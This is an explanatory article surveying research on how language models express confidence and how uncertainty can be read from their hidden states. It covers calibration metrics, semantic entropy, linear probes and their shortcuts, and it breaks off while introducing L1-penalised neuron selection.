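# Reading and Steering Uncertainty in the Hidden States of Language Models

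## What confidence, uncertainty and calibration mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually answers factual questions whether or not its answers are right, so people who rely on it want to know how likely an answer is to be correct. They can ask the model for a numerical estimate, or compute one from the probabilities the network assigns to each token or from how much its answers vary when they repeat the question. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These sources often disagree. Researchers who study uncertainty inside language models try to explain the disagreement and, in some cases, to reduce it by changing the activations directly.

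Papers on this subject use "uncertainty", "confidence" and "calibration" loosely. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between them. Uncertainty is how widely a model's predictions spread over the alternatives, and there is no correct value to check it against. Confidence is an estimate that one particular answer is right, so it can be checked against the facts. Calibration is how well confidence matches results over many answers. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right.

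In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture. Qwen3-14B is an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It answered York and put its confidence at 85%, but the right answer is Glasgow. The researchers had also trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's activations whether the coming answer will be right. The probe estimated a 66.5% chance that the model's answer would be right.

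So the activations did support a lower figure than the one in the text, although 66.5% is still high for a wrong answer. The case shows little more than that. On another question, the model correctly named Times Square with 95% confidence and the probe gave 73%, a reduction of about the same size. Xi and colleagues chose both examples because the gap was around 20 points. One wrong answer also cannot discredit an estimate of 66.5%, since about one in three answers with that estimate should be wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that states 95% confidence in a diagnosis to a physician but gets diagnoses of that kind right only 40% of the time. The fault is the 55-point gap, which can be detected only from a record of many answers.

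### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. In the notation of Liang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector for one token after layer $\ell$ is

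$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{MLP}}$$

The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of that token at that layer, and the running sum that carries it from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 5,120 numbers. The probe in the York example read the hidden state at layer 24 for the last token before the answer began.

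"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend. A feed-forward network multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get a list of activations $m_1, m_2, \dots$, and multiplies that list by a second matrix. Leaving out a constant term, what it adds to the residual stream is

$$\Delta h_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i m_i\, w_i$$

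An MLP neuron is one term of this sum. It has an activation $m_i$, which changes from token to token, and an output vector $w_i$, which is fixed after training. A hidden-state neuron, by contrast, is one of the 5,120 coordinates of $h$. It has no output vector of its own, and every attention head and MLP neuron in the earlier layers can add to it.

Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero or its average and observing what changes. Ablating an MLP neuron removes a single contribution that may affect all 5,120 coordinates of the hidden state, while ablating a hidden-state neuron removes one coordinate of every contribution so far. A finding that "a few neurons" control confidence therefore means quite different things depending on which kind of neuron was ablated.

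After the last layer the network normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from, with logits 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The order is the same, but the prediction looks much more certain. A network can therefore sharpen or flatten its predictions without changing which token is most likely.

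To generate text, the software either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same model can give different answers to the same question because of these random draws.

### Three measures of confidence

**Token probability** is the cheapest measure, because the network computes it anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Long answers come out improbable on that reckoning merely for being long, so researchers usually average over the tokens or pick out one of them. *The First Token Knows* (2026) picks the first token that carries content, skipping openers such as "Answer:". It takes the 100 likeliest candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and computes

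$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

with $K = 100$. $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and greatest when all candidates are equal, so $\phi$ runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single certain token. With $K = 3$, the three-token example above gives 0.24 before the doubling of the logits and 0.60 after it.

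Token probability mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" compete for probability although they are the same answer. Models that reason in writing present another difficulty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the token probabilities of answers from such a model and found them far too high. The model had typically settled on an answer while reasoning, so the answer tokens nearly repeated text it had already written.

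**Semantic entropy** deals with the problem of phrasing by comparing meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the procedure. One samples several answers to the same question, typically ten. A second language model then judges which of them mean the same: two answers go into one group if each entails the other. If a fraction $p_k$ of the samples falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

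$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

This is the discrete version, which can be computed without token probabilities. If three sampled answers all mean Paris, however they are worded, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If the answers are Naples, Rome and Berlin, they form three groups and the entropy is $\log 3$, about 1.10 with natural logarithms.

A medical question from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) makes a fuller example. It describes a man with stomach pain, weight loss and swollen feet and asks for the underlying cause, which is an overgrowth of mucus-producing cells in the stomach. The researchers sampled five answers from DeepSeek-V3.1. Three of them blamed the hormone gastrin, one blamed an autoimmune attack on the stomach's acid-producing cells, and one gave the right cause. The groups hold 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the samples, so

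$$H_{\text{SE}} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The maximum for five samples is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, so this is substantial disagreement. The exact figure depends on a judgement about how to group the samples. The explanation attached to the one right answer described the autoimmune disease. Grouping the samples by their explanations would give only two groups, of three and two, and an entropy of 0.67.

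Measuring semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. It also misses any mistake that a model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero. Liang and colleagues give an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. They also show that token probability can suggest uncertainty when the answers agree. On a question of opinion, the probability was spread over many phrasings of a single stance.

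**Stated confidence** is whatever the model writes about its own reliability: a number, a category such as "almost certain", or hedging words. It is the only one of the three measures that an ordinary user sees. When asked to include such words in its answer to the medical question, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" of the autoimmune disease, which was wrong. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* equates that phrase with 76% confidence, based on surveys of how people use it. On a question about how to bring on a sneeze, stated confidence was instead too low. All five samples gave the same correct answer, so semantic entropy was zero, but the answer that included confidence wording began with "not completely confident".

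The confidence figure a model states is itself generated text. When Qwen3-14B wrote "85" after York, those digits came out of the softmax like any other tokens. The probability of writing "85" need not be 85%. Nothing in the architecture ties the number to the chance that York is correct, so any link between them must come from training.

The confidence a language model expresses can be only loosely tied to a single underlying estimate. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) elicited confidence from five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. They used three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If all three reflected a single estimate, they should rank the questions similarly. The rank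 correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and choice, and −0.07 between number and choice.

Of the 15,000 confidence scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher. In 27% of those high-confidence cases, the same model passed when it had the option. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model that is 90% confident therefore has no reason to pass. These are small models from one family, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the result is a good reason to check which format each study used before comparing their numbers.

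### Scoring confidence against results

Any of these measures can be used to score each answer once it is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more confident. Researchers then compare the scores with which answers were right, mostly using three metrics.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and it averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

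$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

The Brier score is the mean of $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values.

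Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall in one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9 − 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. The six right answers each contribute $0.1^2$ and the four wrong ones $0.9^2$, for a Brier score of (0.06 + 3.24)/10 = 0.33. Every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. If the model instead gives all ten answers with 60% confidence, ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.5. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence still doesn't help in deciding which of the ten answers to trust.

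The Brier score can be split to show what has happened. For a group of answers that share the stated confidence $q_k$, and of which a fraction $o_k$ is right, the mean squared error works out as $(q_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1 - o_k)$. Averaging over the groups with weights $w_k$, and writing $\bar{o}$ for overall accuracy, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}\,(1 - \bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

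The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973 for weather forecasts. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is the credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The last term, "uncertainty" in a narrower sense than the one above, depends only on how often the model is right. For the ten answers at 90%, the sum is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. Restating them at 60% reduces reliability to 0 and leaves resolution at 0.

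Suppose instead the model splits the same ten answers into two groups of five, with four right in the first group and two in the second. The table compares the possibilities.

| Stated confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| First five at 95%, other five at 85% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
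| First five at 80%, other five at 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Changing its confidence scores while keeping their order can reduce ECE to zero, but it leaves AUROC unchanged. Anyone who claims to have improved a model's confidence by shifting the scores it states therefore needs to report both metrics.

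Real models fit most of the cases in this table. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On questions that require combining several documents, it was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that wrote "100%" beside every answer would get the same three scores. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports nearly the same ECE for two models on questions about tables, 0.234 for GPT-4o and 0.235 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% and had an AUROC of 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also badly overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.81, so it tended to state higher confidence when it was right. A simple rescaling of stated confidence would help Gemini 2.5 Flash far more than GPT-4o.

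Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave recent commercial models a short quiz on reading charts. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 98% stated confidence but got 84% of its answers right, while Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89% and got 97% right. These figures are rough because each model had only about a hundred scored answers.

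A model can get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy every time, so a low ECE on its own deserves some suspicion. Something close to this happened when Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers on 842 questions. The models got 28% of these right, and both signals had been calibrated on separate questions. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but it stayed near the average accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with a resolution of 0.032 against 0.064. Its Brier score was also worse, 0.171 against 0.147. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Using fifteen instead of ten raised the figure for stated confidence from 0.033 to 0.037.

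The Brier score is harder to game. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty for stating a confidence of $q$ is $(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Researchers usually compute AUROC over pooled answers to many questions, so a score can do well merely by telling easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues therefore also compute it within questions, comparing right and wrong sampled answers to the same question. A score that gave every sampled answer to a question the same value could have a high pooled AUROC, but its within-question AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Such a score would help a user decide when to consult another source, but not which sampled answer to choose, such as York or Glasgow.

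### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict, for example, whether an answer is right. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states of a running model to change what it writes.

A probe that predicts correctness shows that the hidden state contains information related to correctness, but the model may not use that information when it states a confidence such as 85%. *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a probe can learn the task from its training data without revealing what the hidden state encodes. Hidden states also contain information about the question's wording, and some kinds of question are harder than others, so a probe may predict correctness by recognizing the kind of question.

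To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to alter the signal and see what changes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, for example, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) overwrite the hidden state at one token with the hidden state from a different question and check whether the stated confidence changes accordingly. If it does, something at that position affects the stated confidence. The metrics above are still needed to test whether it also tracks the truth of the answer.

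## Reading uncertainty from hidden states with probes

### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a language model on a few hundred to tens of thousands of questions and save one hidden state from each run, at a layer and token they choose. Most use either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. Reading the end of the prompt takes less compute because the model doesn't have to answer first, but a hidden state from the end of the answer also contains information about what the model wrote.

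Each hidden state $h$ then gets a label, for example 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With logistic regression, a common choice, the probe's estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the estimates fit the labels, while a regularisation penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small. The penalty matters because a hidden state can have thousands of coordinates and training sets are often small. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, trained each probe on at most 300 questions. With more coordinates than questions, a linear model can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore choose the layer and the penalty strength on separate questions, and test the finished probe on questions not used for training or for these choices.

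Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use an even simpler recipe. They average the hidden states that precede right answers, average those that precede wrong ones, and take the difference as the probe's direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. On trivia questions, 160 examples were enough for a robust direction, and 2,560 did as well as 48,540. They prefer a linear probe because the model itself could more plausibly use information in that form while it writes an answer.

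A probe can also do well because of a mistake in the set-up. An early version of the software that Ghosh and colleagues used kept recording hidden states after the model had begun to answer, so states that were supposed to precede the answer contained output tokens. They fixed this and, as a check, trained a probe on the vector that enters the first layer at the last prompt token, before the network has computed anything about the question. This probe's AUROC should be close to 0.5. They discarded one combination of model and dataset for which it was 0.63.

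In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on proprietary models, alongside a method called P(True), which prompts the model to judge its own answer. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones. According to *MultiHaluDet* (2026), their classifier takes as input the hidden state of the last token at the last layer.

### Correctness or semantic entropy as the label

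A probe trained on labels of right or wrong learns to predict errors, whatever their cause. The labels require an answer key, and the probe learns any mistakes in the key. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over distinct meanings, requires no key. A probe trained on it learns to predict whether the model would contradict itself if asked again. Like semantic entropy itself, this probe misses errors that the model makes every time.

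Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is nevertheless the better label, because it is a property of the model and should be easier to find in its hidden states than agreement with an outside key. To build a semantic entropy probe, they generate the model's most likely answer to each question and save its hidden states. They then sample ten more answers at a higher temperature, which makes the random draws more varied, and compute their semantic entropy. A threshold $\gamma$ divides the questions into low and high entropy. They choose the threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible, by minimising

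$$\sum_{j \in \text{low}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{high}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

For four questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.3, the best cut falls between 0.3 and 1.6. The squared distances from each group's mean then add up to 0.29, compared with 1.45 or 2.06 for the other possible cuts. A logistic regression then learns to predict a question's group from the hidden state. Sampling is needed only for training, so the finished probe adds almost no computation to answering a question.

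They tested the method on four sets of factual questions. Llama-2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers, and Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B answered in a sentence. For short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. For sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mainly serve to predict the next word. Probing at the last token of the prompt instead of the end of the answer reduced accuracy only slightly.

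The probe for Llama-2-7B did very well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even at early layers, because many of the questions are yes-or-no and leave little room for different answers. Recognising a yes-or-no question is enough to predict low entropy.

To test whether the probe relied on more than the form of the question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the same trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the chance of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell. Because the questions were the same, this is fairly good evidence that the probe relied on more than their form. But the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages, and the unfamiliar prompts could by themselves have changed its estimates.

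Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes predicted wrong answers about equally well on the kinds of question they were trained on, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03 depending on the model and answer length. On datasets absent from the training data, semantic entropy probes were better in every setting, by 0.105 for Mistral-7B, 0.077 for Llama-2-7B and 0.062 for Llama-3-70B. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe learns patterns in its training set that don't hold elsewhere, such as a subject in which the model does badly. Neither kind of probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers.

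### A probe for the chance of a right answer

Miao and Ungar keep correctness as the label but measure it more finely. They ask the model each question 50 times and use the fraction of right answers, $a$. A question that the model gets right half the time would receive a label of 0 or 1 by luck from a single run, whereas the standard error over 50 runs is about 0.07. Because this label is a number, they use ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise

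$$\sum_i (a_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The hidden states come from the last token of a prompt that asks only for an answer and doesn't mention confidence.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output at layer 21 of 28 correlates with binned accuracy at $r = 0.80$. The average outputs for right and wrong answers are 1.88 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$), which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups were normally distributed with equal variance. On held-out questions, the probe at the best layer explains 55% of the variance in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.55$).

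Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains well-calibrated information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. They find that the hidden-state directions for accuracy and stated confidence are almost unrelated. However, a probe may correlate highly with accuracy because it detects a hard question from the question's representation, not because it reads the model's information about itself. A teacher who had never met a student could similarly predict many of the student's mistakes from the exam paper alone.

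### Predicting mistakes from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They encoded each question with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output. sBERT has no access to Llama and is too small to hold much factual knowledge, but the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets.

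The highest figure came from ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama-3-8B is mostly right in some domains and mostly wrong in others, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the domain. The form of the question can also be a shortcut, since a model can guess the right answer to an either-or question half the time. Errors in the answer key provide another. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn to expect mistakes on such questions.

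Seo and colleagues then removed the either-or questions from HotpotQA and Mintaka, and split Mintaka, ParaRel and Explain so that the training and test questions came from different domains. Their probe is a small neural network rather than a linear model. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether Llama-3-8B's answers are correct.

| Dataset | Probe, original questions | Probe, after controls | Question-only encoder, after controls | One-word token probability, after controls |
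|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ParaRel | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The probe loses between 0.04 and 0.18, so a good part of its original score came from the kind of question. It still beats the encoder by 0.07 to 0.18. Seo and colleagues treat this remainder as the part that reflects the model's own state, but some of it probably still reflects the question. A large model's hidden state may well record whether a footballer is famous or obscure, which is a property of the question that a tiny encoder can't detect.

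Semantic entropy probes have a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues compared theirs with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, weighted by how rare they are (TF-IDF). On factual questions, the probes usually began to work within the first 5% of the network's depth. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, however, the probe at that first useful layer did no better than the TF-IDF classifier. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about popular subjects, the AUROC was 0.80 for the probe and 0.84 for the TF-IDF classifier.

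Deeper layers did better, reaching 0.88 in that example. But Ghosh and colleagues kept only combinations in which some layer beat the word counts, and picking the best of 21 layers on at most 100 questions inflates that layer's score. Their evidence is more convincing for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the best layer scored 0.68 to 0.75 and the word counts scored 0.50 to 0.63.

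Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) address the exam-paper objection most directly in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They used competition mathematics problems with known results for human students and success rates for several models, and trained separate linear probes to predict human difficulty and the model's own success. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.64 with the model's success rate. The corresponding correlations for predictions from word counts were 0.72 and 0.47.

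Hidden states add information about the model's success beyond the words of the problem, although human difficulty is easier to read from them than the model's success is. The two probes also predict different things. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. A probe that had only learned which problems are hard for people should not be able to do that.

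### Comparison with token probabilities

The last column of the table above shows a simple alternative to the probe. Seo and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to answer in one word, which leaves less room for differences in wording, and averaged the highest probabilities it assigned to the first token of its answer. The probe beat this score on all four datasets with the original questions. After the controls, the score was ahead on three, though only by 0.01 to 0.03, and the probe kept a clear lead on Explain, where answers are long. Giving a classifier both the hidden state and the one-word score produced the best result on three of the four datasets, so the hidden state seems to contain information that the score doesn't.

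Probes do better against cruder scores. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports results for Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models on four datasets. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on correctness, beat both perplexity (which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were) and average token entropy in 11 of 12 cases. Semantic entropy probes beat both in only 5 cases and lost to the correctness classifier in 9. These results are worse for semantic entropy probes than those Kossen and colleagues reported, and they suggest that semantic entropy may not be the better training label when the training and test questions are alike.

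*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction from fifty questions by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. The paper uses this direction to pick answers to multiple-choice questions in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On science and general-knowledge tests, this method scored up to 32 percentage points higher than the usual method of choosing the most probable answer text. The paper suggests that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the models' output reflects.

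The usual method is a weak baseline, though. In the three smallest models, it got only 35% to 44% of the science questions right, compared with 45% to 67% for the direction and 25% for guessing among four options. Beating it doesn't show that the output lacks the information. In October 2026 the paper had a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a much more sceptical conclusion.

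Hidden states can also yield an uncertainty score without training on labelled answers. Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, track how quickly each token's hidden state comes to resemble its final form across the layers. On four question sets, their score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of average token entropy. The gain is modest, but without training labels the method can't have learned which topics the model is bad at.

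Ghosh and colleagues had probe readings, stated confidence and repeated samples for 842 questions. On these, the probe's resolution was 0.052, better than the 0.032 of stated confidence but worse than the 0.064 of agreement among sampled answers. The probe needs far less computation than sampling, so it may still be the better choice when a model has to answer many questions quickly.

### Moving a probe to new questions

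In practice, a probe's training questions rarely match the ones users ask. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well probes transfer to different questions, using six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, a large and varied set of trivia questions, to find each model's direction, then applied it unchanged to questions about birth years, cities, Olympic medals and simple sums, and to GSM8K. For comparison, they trained a classifier on OpenAI embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the model being tested.

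On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models. On birth years, cities, medals and sums, the direction outperformed the text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, the direction's AUROC was 0.71 on birth years and 0.88 on cities, against 0.58 and 0.67 for the text classifier. This is good evidence that a probe reads more than the topic, because the text classifier could also use the topic and still did worse on these questions.

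The examples at the extremes are less reassuring, because the scores may reflect how famous a person is rather than how confident the model is. Among the questions Mistral-7B answered correctly, some of the highest scores were for the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and some of the lowest were for those of the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" also tended to have low scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this to mean that the direction tracks confidence, but a measure of fame would produce much the same ranking. The two explanations are hard to separate because models learn more about people who appear more often in their training text.

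On GSM8K the trivia direction failed for every model, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Hidden states do contain a signal about success on mathematics problems, but it seems to lie in a different direction. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on mathematics problems and got an average AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B across three datasets, compared with 0.64 from word counts. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length predicted success better (0.73) than the linear probe did (0.68).

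Longer reasoning makes the probe's task harder. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal remained in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Part of the signal may also be missing, because the more a model works out after reading the question, the less its hidden state at the end of the question can contain about the result.

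Researchers can apply a probe after the model has written some of its reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The probe uses the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of output. It was tested only on runs in which the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for word counts on the same text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of this difference is uncertain (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). A language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted correctness better than the word counts did, and the hidden states did not outperform it across questions.

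### Using another model's hidden states

A probe that reads something private to a model should do better on that model's hidden states than on another model's hidden states for the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the question. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for instance, they trained one probe on Llama's states and others on Qwen's and Gemma's. On mathematics, the other models' states worked as well as the model's own. On factual questions, this held for two of the three models.

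*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result without probes, using larger models fine-tuned to judge answers. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which of Llama3-70B's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen is the stronger model and could often work out the right answer itself, so this result alone is weak evidence about whether Llama has private information about its answers. But when the models saw only the questions, there was still little sign that either had special knowledge of its own reliability.

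Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma would succeed usually predicted Llama's success too. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the advantage grew in the deeper layers. A model's own hidden states still gave no advantage on mathematics problems.

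This suggests that hidden states contain some private information about whether the model can recall a fact. The test is well suited to showing that this information exists, but it exaggerates how much the information is worth on ordinary questions. On questions where the models disagree, a sign that Gemma will succeed is a sign that Llama will fail, so a probe that predicts Llama's success from Gemma's states is penalised for information that helps it on other questions.

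Checking an answer against a supplied document may not require the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds finished answers to a separate observer model and trains a linear probe on the observer's hidden states to detect claims that the document doesn't support. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 on RAGTruth, a collection of such answers from several models. Part of that score came from differences in error rates between tasks and models, and calculating the AUROC within each task and then averaging gave 0.86. Without retraining, the probes reached 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from another benchmark, but they did worse on dialogue and summaries. The evidence needed to judge these answers is in the text, so any capable model can find it. A model's own hidden states are more useful for judging whether it remembers something.

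## Small sets of neurons and features that track uncertainty

Most of the probes described so far give some weight to every coordinate of the hidden state, so they don't show whether the signal is in a few units or spread over thousands. This matters most for intervention, because if a few dozen neurons determined how uncertain a model is, researchers could adjust only those neurons.

### Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty

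Researchers usually look for a small set by changing the penalty on the probe's weights. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, so logistic regression now minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first sum measures how badly the estimates $\hat{p}_i$ fit the labels $y_i$. The second pushes every weight towards zero with the same force $\lambda$, however small the weight is. A squared penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many weights small but nonzero. Under an L1 penalty, a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

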